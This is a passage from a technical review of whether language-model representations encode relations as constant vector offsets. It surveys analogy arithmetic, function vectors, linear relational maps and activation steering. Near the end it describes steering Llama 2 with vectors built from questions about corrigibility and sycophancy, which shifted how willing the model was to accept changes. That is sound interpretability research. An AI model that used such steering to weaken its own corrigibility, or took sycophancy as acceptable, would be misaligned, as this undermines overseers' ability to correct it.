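The sum *China* − *Greece* + *Athens* is (2, −1, −2). Its cosine is 0.68 with *Athens* and 0.11 with *Beijing*, so the arithmetic returns *Athens*, one of the input words. Without the spelling column, the sum is (2, −1), which is exactly the vector for *Beijing*.

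On the real capitals, the rise from 47% to 80% made the arithmetic as accurate as the model itself when it answers in text after seeing five examples in a prompt. For some grammatical relations, the filter has to keep the spelling instead. Feucht and colleagues built a second filter from heads that copy tokens, which raised accuracy on pairs like *code : coding* from about 30% to about 80%. Noun plurals worked with either filter, but verb forms such as *search : searches* worked only with the spelling filter, possibly because the ending reflects agreement with the subject and adds little meaning.

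Feucht and colleagues also tried a filter that sums the matrices of all the heads in the model. It did worse than the selected heads for most relations, except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Opposites failed, as expected, because a symmetric relation can't have a constant offset. Many relations in the second collection also failed, including some that map many words to one answer, such as a word to its capitalized first letter.

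L weakens the unwanted information but doesn't delete it. Each head's matrix covers at most 128 independent directions, but the 80 heads together cover all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues tested how many of these directions the arithmetic needs by keeping only the strongest ones in L and setting the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total, but it didn't improve, so the weaker directions in L were doing little harm.

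### Would the older critiques undo this result?

The search for the nearest word is much easier than it was for word2vec because the candidates are only the words in the relation being tested. The currency relation has 30 countries, for example, so there can be at most 60 candidates. *Mosul* can't be chosen over *Iraq* if Baghdad is the only Iraqi city on the list. The 80% is therefore not comparable with scores from a full vocabulary, such as the low ones Mahajan and colleagues got from final-layer states with about 80,000 candidates.

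The test is stricter than usual in another respect, because it allows the three words in the question as answers. Feucht and colleagues can't have barred them, since the answer was often one of these words when the arithmetic failed. The short list of candidate answers makes the test easier, but by less than it seems to, because when word2vec-style vectors were tested without barring the question's words, the wrong answer was nearly always b or a*, and both are still on the list here.

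Offsets of equal length can pass the honest test only if they lie within 60 degrees of each other. Most of the filtered offsets for capitals must therefore be roughly that parallel, whereas word2vec's offsets for inflections are less parallel on average.

Feucht and colleagues compare their filters with chance, with all the heads together and with prompting, but they don't report Linzen's ONLY-B baseline, which returns the nearest neighbour of b. The omission matters little here, because the question's words are allowed as answers, so the nearest neighbour of b is b itself and ONLY-B would score zero. A comparison with shuffled pairs would be more useful, because countries and capitals also differ as groups.

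The result also comes from a single model, the only one for which Feucht and colleagues have released code. They compare accuracy across layers and highlight the best, which inflates both the raw and the filtered scores. None of this seems likely to explain a difference of 33 percentage points between two scores computed from the same words and candidates.

### Word length and other distractors

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view using a different method in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each vector stands for one concept. They searched these vectors for parallelograms and for trapezoids, in which two offsets are parallel but differ in length, and found mostly noise.

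To find out why, they examined the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b for word pairs with known relations. Most of the candidate shapes were far from parallelograms or trapezoids. At the earliest layer, the offsets differed mainly in the difference in last-token length between the two words in each pair. In *Austria : Vienna :: Switzerland : Bern*, for instance, *Switzerland* is by far the longest word, so the offset from *Switzerland* to *Bern* includes a large drop in length that the offset from *Austria* to *Vienna* lacks.

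Li and colleagues call such properties distractor features, though they couldn't always identify what a distractor represented. They removed them with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions in which the offsets of different relations are far apart while the offsets within each relation are close together. For a direction w, it maximises

(wᵀ B w) / (wᵀ W w)

where B measures the variation between relations and W the variation within them. Word length varies a lot within the capitals relation and hardly helps to tell capitals from other relations, so the method discards it. Afterwards the offsets fell into much tighter clusters, and the shapes came closer to parallelograms and trapezoids. The relations were easier to separate in the middle of the model, at layer 12, than in the early layers.

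Some of this improvement is built into the method, which takes offsets known to belong to the same relation and searches for directions in which they agree. A hidden state in this model has 2,304 numbers, so with a small set of pairs, some directions will show agreement by chance. Feucht and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they chose their heads with a copying task rather than with the analogies themselves.

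The informal write-up *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that a linear regression can recover the number of characters in a token from its vector in the token table. It also reports that the average offset between countries and capitals that are single tokens explained 18.58% of the variance in held-out pairs, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

The write-up calls this weaker than "real word2vec", on the expectation that word2vec's figure would be closer to 100%, which is far too high. If the share of variance is the squared cosine between a new offset and the average offset, it roughly equals the offset concentration when the average includes many offsets. 18.58% would then correspond to a concentration of about 0.19, close to word2vec's figure for facts about the world. On this measure, the token table is about as regular as word2vec.

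A distractor for an analogy may still be useful to the model. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* found that changing the length direction in one model strongly affected whether it ended lines after 80 characters. A reader removed the direction from another model, Pythia-70m, and saw almost no effect on where it broke lines. Models may therefore use this information differently, or a model may store it in more than one direction.

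Feucht et al. and Li et al. agree that a hidden state contains much more than the part a given relation changes, and that this extra information can hide a parallelogram. What counts as extra depends on the relation. Spelling is extra when the relation is between countries and capitals, but it is what changes between *code* and *coding*. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular relation forms parallelograms in some part of the hidden state, chosen without looking at the answers, than to ask whether hidden states as a whole do.

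### Can a model make good analogies without parallelograms?

If language models solved analogies by completing parallelograms, we might expect better analogies to form clearer parallelograms in their hidden states. Testing this requires human judgments of which analogies are good.

In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected about 30 human answers to each of several hundred questions such as *wrench : toolbox :: goldfish : ?*. They ranked the whole vocabulary of GloVe and of word2vec by two rules, the parallelogram and similarity to b alone (Linzen's ONLY-B). When the two rules ranked a human answer differently, similarity to b ranked it higher in 57% of cases with GloVe and 54% with word2vec. The parallelogram did about as well as similarity to b on the most popular answers, but worse on the rest.

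People may simply have given the first related word that came to mind, so Peterson and colleagues also asked them to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were. Parallel offsets in word2vec and GloVe predicted these ratings best for relations such as *farmer : tractor*, and failed completely for synonyms and contrasts. The ratings could also depend on which pair came first, which the cosine between two offsets cannot capture because it is the same in either order.

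*Parallelograms Strike Back* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six language models on the same questions. Raters gave the answers of five models significantly higher average scores than people's answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage came from the weak answers that a minority of people gave, and it largely disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answers.

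They then looked for parallelograms inside the four models whose hidden states are open to inspection. They recorded hidden states at every fourth layer and, for each completed analogy, computed the cosine between the offsets a* − a and b* − b. A regression measured how well this cosine predicted human ratings:

| Source of the vectors | Standardised coefficient (β) |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.094 |
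| Qwen3-32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 |

A coefficient of 0.193 means that when the cosine rises by one standard deviation, the predicted rating rises by 0.193 standard deviations. This relationship is weak even for GloVe, where it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. It is weaker still for the language models, though they produced better analogies on average than people did.

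Liu and colleagues obtained the figures for the language models by feeding in words one at a time. When they took the hidden states from a complete sentence, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", the predictions were even worse. This is probably partly because each word in the sentence follows different text, so the offset between two words also includes the difference between their contexts. The fixed phrase that Feucht and colleagues used avoids this problem.

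Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily produce good analogies by storing words in parallelograms, and that the parallelogram may describe good analogies but not how anyone produces them. This is reasonable, but the test could easily have missed parallelograms because it used unfiltered hidden states and its coefficients combine all the sampled layers, including any where the relation is hard to see. Most of the relations were also loose, and even word2vec's offsets are hardly consistent for these. Capitals in the middle layers of Llama-2 are a far more favourable case for finding parallelograms.

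Another of their results suggests that a filter might help here too. After they fine-tuned GloVe so that b − a + a* landed closer to b*, human ratings correlated better with how close the sum came to the answer (0.24, up from 0.16). Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with hidden states after applying Feucht and colleagues' filter.

### Rotations instead of offsets

Parallelograms may also fit poorly because subtraction is the wrong operation. Many systems that turn a sentence into a single vector give every vector a length of 1, which places all sentences on a sphere. The same change can then have a different offset at each starting point, as with weekdays on a circle.

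Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, propose a way to compare such changes. For each pair, they measure the arrow that runs along the sphere from the original sentence n to the changed sentence v. They then rotate the sphere so that n lands on a fixed reference point, which brings the arrows from all pairs to the same place, and average them:

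p = (1/M) Σ R(nᵢ) log(nᵢ → vᵢ)

Here M is the number of pairs, R(nᵢ) is the rotation, and log(nᵢ → vᵢ) is the arrow, whose length is the angle between nᵢ and vᵢ. To predict the negation of a new sentence, the method rotates p back to that sentence and follows the rotated arrow.

They tried this on three embedding models and seven languages, with sentences that they made negative, conditional or more polite. The score is the average cosine between the predicted vector and the vector of the real changed sentence. Negation scored 0.788, conditionals 0.780 and politeness 0.762. But an average offset, adapted to the sphere, did about as well as the rotations:

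| Method | English grammar | English meaning | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation to a reference point | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Average offset | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

So there is little evidence here that rotations should replace offsets. For small changes the two are bound to be similar, because a short arc is almost straight. Also, neither baseline uses the original sentence's vector unchanged. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may be close before any method is applied, and a high cosine could reflect that closeness, as in the ONLY-B problem for words.

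The experiment also used sentence embeddings rather than the hidden states of single words in a generative language model. Rotations still describe cyclic relations, such as the order of the months, better than subtraction does. For relations such as country to capital, the evidence so far favours filtering the vectors and still subtracting them.

### Small transformers trained on made-up analogies

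Researchers can avoid the effects of spelling and word length by training a model on invented words. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on an artificial language of 20 entities in two groups of ten. Each entity has a counterpart that plays the same role in the other group. If a relation leads from A to B in the first group, it also leads from A's counterpart to B's counterpart in the second.

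A special token, f, means "the counterpart of". Training includes most of the counterparts, and the model has to infer the rest from the roles. By default, Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the counterparts, which is one per run when each group has ten entities. They averaged their results over three runs.

The model first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later found the missing counterparts. To see whether it stored them as offsets, Minegishi and colleagues computed

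cos(u_t − e_s, e_f)

where e_s and e_f are the token-table vectors of the source entity and of f, and u_t is the target's row in the unembedding. This cosine rose along with accuracy. In other words, the steps from entities to their counterparts came to point more nearly in one direction, the direction of the vector for f. This is the most direct sign of a shared offset in any of these models, although the offset runs between two different tables.

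The constant offset didn't always appear. The model failed to find the missing counterparts when the language had only 100 relations, when its vectors had 64 numbers instead of 128, or when a training penalty on large weights was too strong. In some settings it learned to find them and later lost the ability. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce a constant offset, but doesn't guarantee one even in a language designed for it.

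Minegishi and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using prompts that describe two small groups of invented entities. Here they relied on a different measure, Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between counterparts:

E = Σ |h_i − h_j|², summed over all pairs of counterparts i and j

In both models, the energy fell in the later layers as the right answer became more probable. They found similar results in Llama models.

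A fall in Dirichlet energy is poor evidence of parallelograms, because the energy depends on the lengths of the offsets and ignores their directions. Three pairs that all have the offset (2, 0) have an energy of 12. Three pairs with the offsets (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) have an energy of 3, though no two of these offsets point the same way. The energy can also change because the vectors get longer or shorter, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. Their two-dimensional plots do show the groups lining up by layer 21 of the smaller Gemma model, but such plots can make offsets look more parallel than they are. Measuring the cosines between Gemma's offsets, for both true and shuffled counterparts, would be a better test.

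## Does a transformer compute relations by adding a vector?

For a few simple relations, a transformer's later layers do something close to adding a fixed vector. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that turned *Poland* into *Warsaw* also made the right capital the top prediction for about one country in five. For most relations, a constant offset does much worse than a map that can also stretch and rotate the hidden state. Experiments on newer models suggest that the offset specifies the relation and the facts come from the hidden state.

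### From Poland to Warsaw

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium a worked example, that Paris is the capital of France, and asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the unembedding to the hidden state after every layer instead of only the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

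The top tokens were fragments such as *A* and *St* up to layer 14, *Poland* from layer 15 to layer 18, and *Warsaw* from layer 19 onwards. Without the worked example, the model reached *Poland* at layer 18 but ended on *The*, so the example seems to prompt the switch from *Poland* to *Warsaw*. The same switch from question word to answer appeared when models capitalised a colour word (*brown* to *Brown*) or put a verb into the past tense. Merullo and colleagues found this switch in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and it was sharper in the larger models.

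In the Poland example, the feedforward block at layer 19 makes the switch. If x is the hidden state just before that block and o is the block's output, then

x (read out as *Poland*) + o = new state (read out as *Warsaw*)

The equation is informative only if the same o works for another country. To test this, Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat a meaningless pattern, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is *China*, and nothing in the prompt suggests capitals. As the model processed each prompt, they replaced the outputs of the feedforward blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the o saved from the Poland question. In this example, *Beijing* became the model's top prediction.

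They did the same for the other two relations, each time with a vector from a single example:

| Relation | Source of the vector | Right answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | *Poland* to *Warsaw* | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Uppercasing | *brown* to *Brown* | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | *abolish* to *abolished* | 7.8% | about 19% |

Adding the vector often raised the right answer's rank without bringing it to first place. On an average that gives most weight to high ranks, capitals rose from about 10th to 3rd and the past tenses of regular verbs from about 7th to 3rd. The most common failure was that the vector had no real effect, and the country usually stayed in first place. Occasionally another city came first, such as *Vienna* for *Armenia*.

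### How close is this to an honest test?

In two respects, this resembles the analogy test that allows a program to return words from the question. *China* is a permitted answer, and *Beijing* has to score higher than every other token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. The prompt also favours *China*, so the vector has to overcome that bias.

The softmax algebra shows by how much. Let h be the final hidden state without the added vector, v the total that the transplant adds, and e_w the row of the unembedding for token w. If we ignore normalisation and any reaction from the later attention blocks, *Beijing* beats *China* only if

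(e_Beijing − e_China) · v > (e_China − e_Beijing) · h

The right-hand side is the logarithm of how many times more probable *China* was to begin with. If *China* was 50 times as probable as *Beijing*, the vector has to favour *Beijing* by more than ln 50, or about 3.9. Word2vec has to meet a similar condition on the honest test, where the offset must move b more than halfway to b*. Both methods typically fail by returning b. Their scores are also similar, at 21.3% for capitals here and about 20% for word2vec on the whole Google test set, though the questions differ too much for a close comparison.

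The transplant has an advantage over ordinary analogy arithmetic because it inserts o in six layers, which is roughly like multiplying an offset by six. Merullo and colleagues report that replacing several blocks at once appears to be necessary. The capitals also rank about 10th on average before the transplant, so a state predicting *China* already favours *Beijing* over nearly all other tokens. Linzen's baselines showed the same head start in word vectors.

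That head start matters because v is the same for every country and so can't contain the fact that Beijing is China's capital. Compare two capitals as candidates:

score(Beijing) − score(Paris) = (e_Beijing − e_Paris) · h + (e_Beijing − e_Paris) · v

The last term doesn't depend on the country. If one vector gives *Beijing* for China and *Paris* for France, the difference must come from the hidden state h. The vector can raise capitals as a class and lower countries, but h has to favor the right capital. This would explain why the transplant fails so often for countries. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium only weakly associates rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. For US states, the share with no effect was lower, at about 20%.

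*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes an idealised model in which each answer vector is the sum of a part shared by the whole task, a part that identifies the individual item, and noise. If a transformer can extract the shared part from the examples in a prompt, adding it to any query word from the same task should give the right answer. The paper assumes that vectors have this structure, so it explains how the arithmetic could work but is not evidence that vectors in real models have the same structure.

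The transplant shows that one feedforward output can work in place of others, but not that GPT-2 adds nearly the same vector when someone asks it for the capital of China without a transplant. Stored-vector tests like those of Feucht and colleagues can't show this either, because the experimenter does the arithmetic. A more direct check would be to record the feedforward outputs for many countries and measure how parallel they are, as Fournier and colleagues did for word offsets.

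The results also transferred only partly to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, where the procedure worked well for uppercasing but had weaker, though still positive, effects on capitals and past tenses. Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers and prompts by hand for GPT-2 Medium, so GPT-J may rely less on the mechanism, or the settings may not suit it. The abstract of their preprint described "a simple linear update applied by the feedforward networks". The version published in 2024 fits the evidence better because it narrows this to an additive update "typically applied" by those networks, for "some relational tasks".

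### Recall from training, but not copying

The switch from *Poland* to *Warsaw* disappears when the prompt already contains the answer. Merullo and colleagues added the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" before the question and read out the layers again. *Warsaw* was the top token from layer 16 onward, and *Poland* never appeared.

They then removed feedforward blocks from the top of each model downwards, a sixth of them at a time. In two of the tasks, the model saw a worked example and then had to name the colour of one object in a list of coloured objects. The tasks differed only in whether the example's answer was *silver* or *Silver*. With *silver*, the model could copy a colour such as *brown* from the list, but with *Silver* it had to produce *Brown*, which wasn't in the list. Removing 24 feedforward blocks from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, reduced accuracy by 17 points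 on the lowercase task and by 73 points, to 1%, on the capitalised one.

This is good evidence that the later feedforward blocks matter for recalling things learned in training, while attention can copy from the prompt without much help from them. It is weaker evidence that the blocks add a constant vector, because removing a block removes everything it computes, including anything specific to one country. The large drop could therefore occur even if the block didn't add a constant vector.

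### Vectors that stand for a task

A constant vector can do more if most of the model's layers have yet to run. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for vectors that represent a task a model has learned from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word.

Todd et al. started with prompts containing ten example pairs and a new word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its saved average. If the right answer became more probable, that head was carrying information about the task. They kept the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effects across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task.

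Todd and colleagues added this vector about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with a query word but no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only query words that the model gets right when the prompt includes ten examples. With the vector, GPT-J's accuracy on capitals was 83.2%.

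Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not word offsets, partly because one function vector can produce opposites and another can take *Sunday* to *Monday* and *December* to *January*. No constant offset between word vectors can represent a symmetric or cyclic relation. But the proof of this assumes that a word has the same vector whether it is the question or the answer. A hidden state a third of the way through a model need not represent *hot* in the same way as the final state that predicts *hot*, so the proof alone doesn't rule out a constant offset from the earlier states to the final ones.

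Their evidence from different layers is more convincing. Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect in the last third of the model. If they moved the hidden state straight to the answer, they should work at least as well near the end. Merullo's vectors, by contrast, work in late layers and do little in early ones. Part of the late drop for function vectors may occur because hidden states have grown longer by then, which would make a vector of fixed length have less effect.

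The effect also depends on the query. GPT-J's vector for capitals gives *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid* when decoded on its own through the unembedding. But when Todd and colleagues added it to a prompt about South Africa, the tokens that gained most were the beginnings of *Pretoria*, *Johannesburg*, *Durban* and *Cape Town*. A vector added after the last layer couldn't do this, because it would favour the same tokens for every country. The later layers must be combining the vector with information about South Africa.

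The tokens that a function vector promotes explain only part of its effect. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched each function vector's scores for its 100 most promoted tokens. These substitutes scored 58.1% on capitals but only 4.8% on opposites, where the real vector scored 48.2%. Finding capitals may therefore be closer than finding opposites to simply promoting one class of words. However, the comparison is noisy, because a substitute that matched scores for the whole vocabulary did worse on capitals, at 29.0%.

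A single vector also can't represent some tasks well. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats such a vector as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt and uses a simplified form of attention to derive limits on what it can do. In Llama-7B, one vector could not solve general tasks built on one-to-one pairings. With uppercasing, for example, the model produced the right letter but not reliably the right case.

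### A parallelogram of tasks

If tasks have vectors, the vectors might form parallelograms of their own. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (*Italy*), another is to copy the last (*France*), and a third is to give the capital of the first (*Rome*). They combined the three function vectors to make a fourth:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

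The fourth vector should make the model answer *Paris*. In this parallelogram, the offset from "first copy" to "last copy" represents switching from the first item to the last.

Todd and colleagues built eight such vectors, replacing the capital with other changes to the item. The table compares each composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the combined task:

| Task on the last item | GPT-J, direct | GPT-J, composed | Llama 2 13B, direct | Llama 2 13B, composed | Llama 2 70B, direct | Llama 2 70B, composed |
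|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 15% | 60% | 73% | 37% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 64% | 76% | 63% | 70% | 93% | 94% |
| First letter, capitalised | 76% | 95% | 89% | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| Maker of a product | 30% | 41% | 44% | 60% | 34% | 34% |
| Past tense | 18% | 29% | 22% | 24% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 28% | 29% | 43% | 53% | 69% | 69% |
| Opposite | 2% | 7% | 26% | 17% | 43% | 47% |
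| French translation | 16% | 6% | 32% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

In the largest model, every composed vector did at least as well as the direct one. For capitals in GPT-J, the composed vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt. Translation with vectors failed in all three models, though Llama 2 70B translated the last word correctly 84% of the time when given ten examples. The composed vector for capitals worked in the smallest and largest models, but its accuracy dropped to 37% in the middle one, so model size doesn't explain the pattern.

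The scores come from the model's own output over its whole vocabulary, so they can't have been inflated by excluding input words from the candidate answers. But Todd and colleagues measured only the answers, and two vectors can produce the same answers without being close together. The paper also reports no counterpart to Linzen's baselines, such as adding "last copy" and "first capital" without subtracting "first copy", so it is hard to tell how much the subtraction contributes.

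*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) trained one vector for opposites and another for English-to-French translation, then added them, without subtraction, to get the French opposite of an English word. A vector trained directly on the combined task did better, as expected, but the sum was competitive. Adding task vectors can therefore work even for translation when the vectors are trained rather than computed by averaging.

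### When an offset is not enough

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, compared a constant offset with a linear map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix first:

- offset alone: o ≈ s + b
- full map: o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state. The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed W from the model for eight example subjects and averaged the results. The average tended to understate the real changes, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

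A made-up example with two numbers shows why the matrix matters. The first number stores a musician's instrument, with 1 for the trumpet and −1 for the guitar, and the second is the one the output step uses. Miles Davis starts at (1, 0) and has to reach (1, 1). Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, starts at (−1, 0) and has to reach (−1, −1). The two offsets, (0, 1) and (0, −1), average to zero, so adding their average changes neither starting point. A matrix gets both answers right by copying the first number into the second, but an offset can't move information from one part of the hidden state to another.

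Hernandez and colleagues scored each map by how often its top token matched the model's own prediction for new subjects. They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. In 48% of the relations, they found maps that matched the model's prediction for a majority of subjects. The full map beat the offset alone in every category they tried, including facts, common sense, grammar and social biases. They conclude that the matrix and the constant are both necessary.

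Another sign that the matrix matters is that agreement drops without it. With β set to 0, only the constant b remains, so the map gives the same answer for every subject, and average agreement in GPT-J falls from 59% to 17%. (The 17% is not the score for the offset rule, which keeps s.) The matrix can also be used to change the model's answers. When Hernandez and colleagues used it to calculate a change to the subject's hidden state, the model switched to the intended answer in about 81% of cases on average.

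This doesn't contradict the Poland experiment, because the offsets start from different hidden states. Merullo's vector acts late, at the position where the model is about to answer, when the hidden state already decodes to *Poland*. Hernandez's offset has to get from a middle-layer representation of the subject to the final prediction, which includes extracting the answer.

The full map also failed on some relations. No method matched GPT-J's answers for more than 6% of company chief executives, though GPT-J could name 69 of them correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the names of people and companies form too large a set to encode linearly at a single layer.

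For inflected forms, the constant may be the dispensable part. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Llama-7b the matrix without the constant did nearly as well as the full map, and concludes that the models encode these relations by multiplication rather than addition. In word2vec, by contrast, inflections have the most regular offsets of any group. But the two operations are hard to separate here. If all the subjects' hidden states share a component m, so that s = m + s′, then

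Ws = Wm + Ws′

and Wm is the same for every subject. The matrix can therefore supply a constant shift without a separate b.

How many relations count as linear also depends on how researchers fit the map. For kinds of facts where Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained W and b on many more examples to predict the answer's row in the unembedding. On subjects held back from training, the maps scored 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films, in the best layer. A score of 1 means that the right answer always ranked first in the vocabulary, and 0.5 that it typically ranked second. A linear map can evidently recover more of a model's knowledge than the 48% suggested. But a trained map can find information that the model doesn't use in this way, whereas Hernandez and colleagues derived theirs from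 the model's own computation.

### What the constant contributes in newer models

The differences between relations persist in recent models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) refitted the maps on OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model. The map for capitals matched the model 87.5% of the time, while the map for people's fathers matched it 7.5% of the time.

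They also took the maps apart. A map has a subject term, βWs, and a constant, b, and they tried combining the subject term from one relation with the constant from another. For this they used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and 24 athletes. The table shows how many right answers each combination gave:

| Relation | Own subject term | Subject term from the paired relation | Constant alone |
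|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The map still gave 12 capitals when the subject term for "largest city" was combined with the constant for "capital". The constant determines which relation the map computes, but it does not identify a particular capital by itself. This matches the earlier algebra, which implied that the Poland vector could select capitals as a class but not the capital of a particular country.

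The result also points to a different kind of parallelogram. If two relations had exactly the same subject term, then for every country

o_capital − o_largest city = b_capital − b_largest city

and the right-hand side is constant. The step from the state that predicts *Istanbul* to the one that predicts *Ankara* would equal the step from *Sydney* to *Canberra*. The offset would connect two questions about the same country, instead of connecting a country with its capital. But the evidence comes from just four relations in two closely related pairs, and the intact map itself found only 12 of the 22 capitals. Less similar relations, such as a country's capital and its currency, might need different matrices.

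Rohweder and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which relations have good linear maps without using the relation itself. They measured how strongly each subject's hidden state favoured the answer after the neutral prompt "is known for". Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this measure correlated with map quality at 0.74. In six other models, including the recent Qwen3.8 27B, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. A linear map seems to work best when the subject's hidden state already favours the answer without the relation, though how often the subject and answer occur together in the training text also matters.

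Both this study and the original one count an answer as a match if its first token is right, which inflates the scores for some relations. For example, when asked where people had studied, OLMo began its answer with *University* for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match all 54 answers without identifying any of the universities.

### One step or two?

Some questions require two relations in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birth year. If a model handles each relation as a separate step, the director's name should show up partway through the layers, as *Poland* did before *Warsaw*. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for such intermediate answers in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, using the same readout as Merullo and colleagues.

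They found both patterns in Llama 3 3B. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite almost always appeared first, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. A model can evidently go from film to year without a readable intermediate step.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then tested whether the direct route is associated with a constant offset. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit one offset from the question's vector in the token table to the answer's row in the unembedding. On the remaining examples, they measured the cosine between the question's vector plus the offset and the correct answer's row. Across 12 tasks, signs of an intermediate step were weaker where the offset fitted better (r² = 0.65). Results were similar in other Llama and OLMo models, and the fit of a linear map predicted the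 route less well than the fit of an offset did.

This is the best evidence from recent models that pure offsets play some part in how a transformer computes an answer, but it has a familiar weakness. Birth years are similar tokens, so their unembedding rows probably lie close together. An offset that leads to the middle of that cluster would then have a high cosine with every year, even if it didn't match each film with the right one. Repeating the measurement with the years shuffled among the films would show how much the fit depends on the correct pairs.

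## Do the same weaknesses appear when offsets are used to steer a model?

Some of them do. Researchers compute a steering vector from pairs of contrasting texts, but different pairs often give different directions. The vector's effect can also depend on an irrelevant cue, such as whether the desired answer is labelled A or B. On a standard collection of test behaviours, steering pushed Llama 2 7B away from the desired answer on about a third of the questions. Input exclusion, which greatly raised analogy scores, has no direct counterpart in steering, because a steered model may write anything, including what it would have written without the vector.

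### One pair or hundreds

Activation addition takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Turner and colleagues tried that vector on GPT-2-XL with the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

In analogy notation, "Hate" is a, "Love" is a* and the prompt to be continued is b. As in 3CosAdd, the whole offset comes from one pair, so it includes anything peculiar to that pair. Some vectors worked on one model but failed on another. The difference between "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made GPT-2-XL write that the tower's visitors go to the Vatican, but the same pair failed on Llama-13B, as did the pair for anger. Turner and colleagues also tried different pairs until they found some that worked, and printed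 the most compelling of three completions, so their examples are weak evidence of how often the method succeeds.

The "Love" minus "Hate" vector did work in a larger test on film reviews. OPT, an open model from Meta, continued 44.5% of negative reviews in a positive tone without the vector and 56.4% with it. For Llama 3, the share rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. Both models wrote less fluently when steered.

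Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair is one multiple-choice question followed by either of its two answer letters. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept such changes, the positive text ends with the letter for yes and the negative text with the letter for no. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the hidden states h⁺ and h⁻ at the letter and averaged the differences over N questions:

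s = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

This is the average offset of 3CosAvg, computed from hidden states instead of word vectors. They added s at every position after the user's prompt. On held-out questions about corrigibility, this raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. On those about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

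Like any average offset, s is the difference between the centres of two groups, so pairing the texts differently would not change it. Both groups contain the same questions, so the questions' topics cancel out.

### Do the pairs agree on a direction?

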